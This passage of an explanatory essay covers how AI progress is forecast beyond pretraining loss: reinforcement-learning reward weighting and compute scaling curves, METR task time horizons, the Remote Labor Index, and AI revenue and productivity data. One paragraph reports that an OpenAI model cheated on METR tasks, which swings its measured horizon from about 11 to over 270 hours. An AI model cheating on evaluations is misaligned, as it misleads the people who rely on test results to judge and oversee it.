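Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a maths problem and a program finds that four have the right answer. Each correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25. A simple version of the method weights each attempt by its reward minus the average. The weight is 0.75 for a correct attempt, so training makes its tokens more probable, and −0.25 for a wrong one, so training makes its tokens less probable. If all 16 attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model therefore needs some ability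 from pretraining before this kind of training can help it.

A model that goes from solving a problem once in 100 attempts to solving it 90 times in 100 has gained a practical ability, even though it could already find the solution by luck. Long training may also produce new methods. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) cites a study, ProRL, in which a small model learned ways of solving problems that it had lacked before.

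A pretraining curve can't describe these gains, because it relates compute to the probability the model assigns to text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning rewards the outcome of a whole attempt, which may include thousands of tokens of the model's own reasoning or, for agents, a series of actions on a computer. Two copies of a pretrained model start with the same loss but can end up with very different abilities if one gets much more reinforcement learning.

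Developers have quickly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on this stage for R1-Zero, or 3.75 percent of the compute used for pretraining. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute on its reasoning model o3 as on the earlier o1.

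Khatri and colleagues wanted to make the results of this spending predictable. They fitted the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where R is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of reinforcement-learning compute. R₀ is the starting share, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to a value they found for their own recipe, a model makes 20 percent of the possible gain by half of C_mid, 80 percent by twice C_mid and 94 percent by four times C_mid.

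Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and held out 1,000 for testing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate at 100,000. The fits also helped them compare methods, because some methods that look best early in training level off at a low pass rate. In one experiment, computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61.

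These forecasts cover a doubling of compute for one model on one set of problems, and the test problems resemble the training problems. Gains on them may not carry over to other tests. When the researchers processed fewer problems at a time, scores on separate tests stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that extrapolation works well up to about twice the compute for maths, but less reliably for coding and planning. It reports that most training runs end long before performance nears its ceiling, so a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits them about as well as a curve that levels off.

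### The length of tasks that agents can finish

Some forecasters use the length of tasks that AI can complete instead of loss or compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called the 50 percent time horizon. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people took. The horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success.

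The time-horizon measure assumes that how long a task takes a human is a good guide to its difficulty for an AI. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do a professional's daily work. The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers on their first day, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score.

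Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data, including an 80 percent horizon for users who need more reliability.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

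By then the test was nearly too easy for the models, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, with these tasks added, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

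One can forecast from this trend by extending a line through past models' horizons, plotted by release date. This assumes that spending, training methods and the trend's other causes will keep advancing at the same pace. But the pace has changed. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every 210 days, and tenfold if it doubles about every 110 days.

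In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March, Cotra already considered that forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November result, a working week of about 40 hours, was near the top of Cotra's range, though it was measured on a revised set of tasks.

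A related forecast was further off. It concerned the no-CoT time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who measure this horizon had estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, they estimate that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, years ahead of that trend.

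The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. How METR scores cheating by models can change a horizon even more. Metavert reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

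Progress was also slower where people had to judge the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Still, the best models rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on these tasks. OpenAI reported a similar gap, with its models doing worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original tasks.

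### Work that someone would pay for

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes closer to measuring usefulness. AI agents attempt projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

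This measure uses real freelance commissions, and few measures of AI have risen as much in 13 months. But the best model still fell short of the professional on more than half of the projects. GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 percent even though its METR horizon was about a working week, so the difficulty of a freelance project evidently depends on more than its length.

Employers can also test models on their own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that scored highest on its own index of AI capabilities. A model that falls short of that standard can still save time if checking and correcting its work is quicker than doing the task from scratch.

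### Revenue and productivity

Customers are paying for language models, though in 2020 the OpenAI colleague could not imagine anyone paying for GPT-3's output. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its November 2026 securities filing. Revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain, because some may be experimenting with tools they will later drop. It also doesn't show that selling the models is profitable, and Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter.

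If AI helps people produce more per hour, the gain should eventually appear in productivity statistics. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs so far "debatable and not large".

US labour productivity has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, compared with about 1.3 percent from 2013 to 2019. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that there is too little data to attribute the difference to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers found that total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy turns all its inputs into output, had grown little. They compared this to the 1990s, when labour productivity also accelerated before total factor productivity did.

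*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* argues that AI has probably begun to raise productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson has bet the economist Bob Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8 percent a year from 2020 to 2029. Even if Brynjolfsson wins, the average alone won't show how much of the growth came from AI.

AI revenue can grow fast while productivity gains stay small. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter comes to $68 billion a year, about 0.2 percent of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion, and some of that money comes from abroad. Official statistics can also miss part of the benefit, because GDP largely leaves out the value of free digital services, including chatbots, as RAND points out.

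### What a loss curve could have contributed

Even if a forecaster in 2020 had known the exact pretraining loss of every model trained by 2026, they could not have predicted results on the Remote Labor Index without also knowing how often a model with a given loss completes a freelance project before any post-training, how much reinforcement learning developers would do, and how much that training would raise the completion rate. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to one model and dataset at a time. They leave to future research a law that also covers pretraining compute, model size and training data.

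Lower pretraining loss probably made later training more effective. In the same study, a much larger model called Scout had a higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model, and overtook it with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. But the two models differed in design as well as size, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from lower loss.

Codex is the case where a loss curve could have helped most. With the code loss and pass rates of several smaller models, OpenAI could have reasonably forecast how many HumanEval problems the 12-billion-parameter model would solve. Finding out how many programmers would pay for its suggestions still required selling Copilot.
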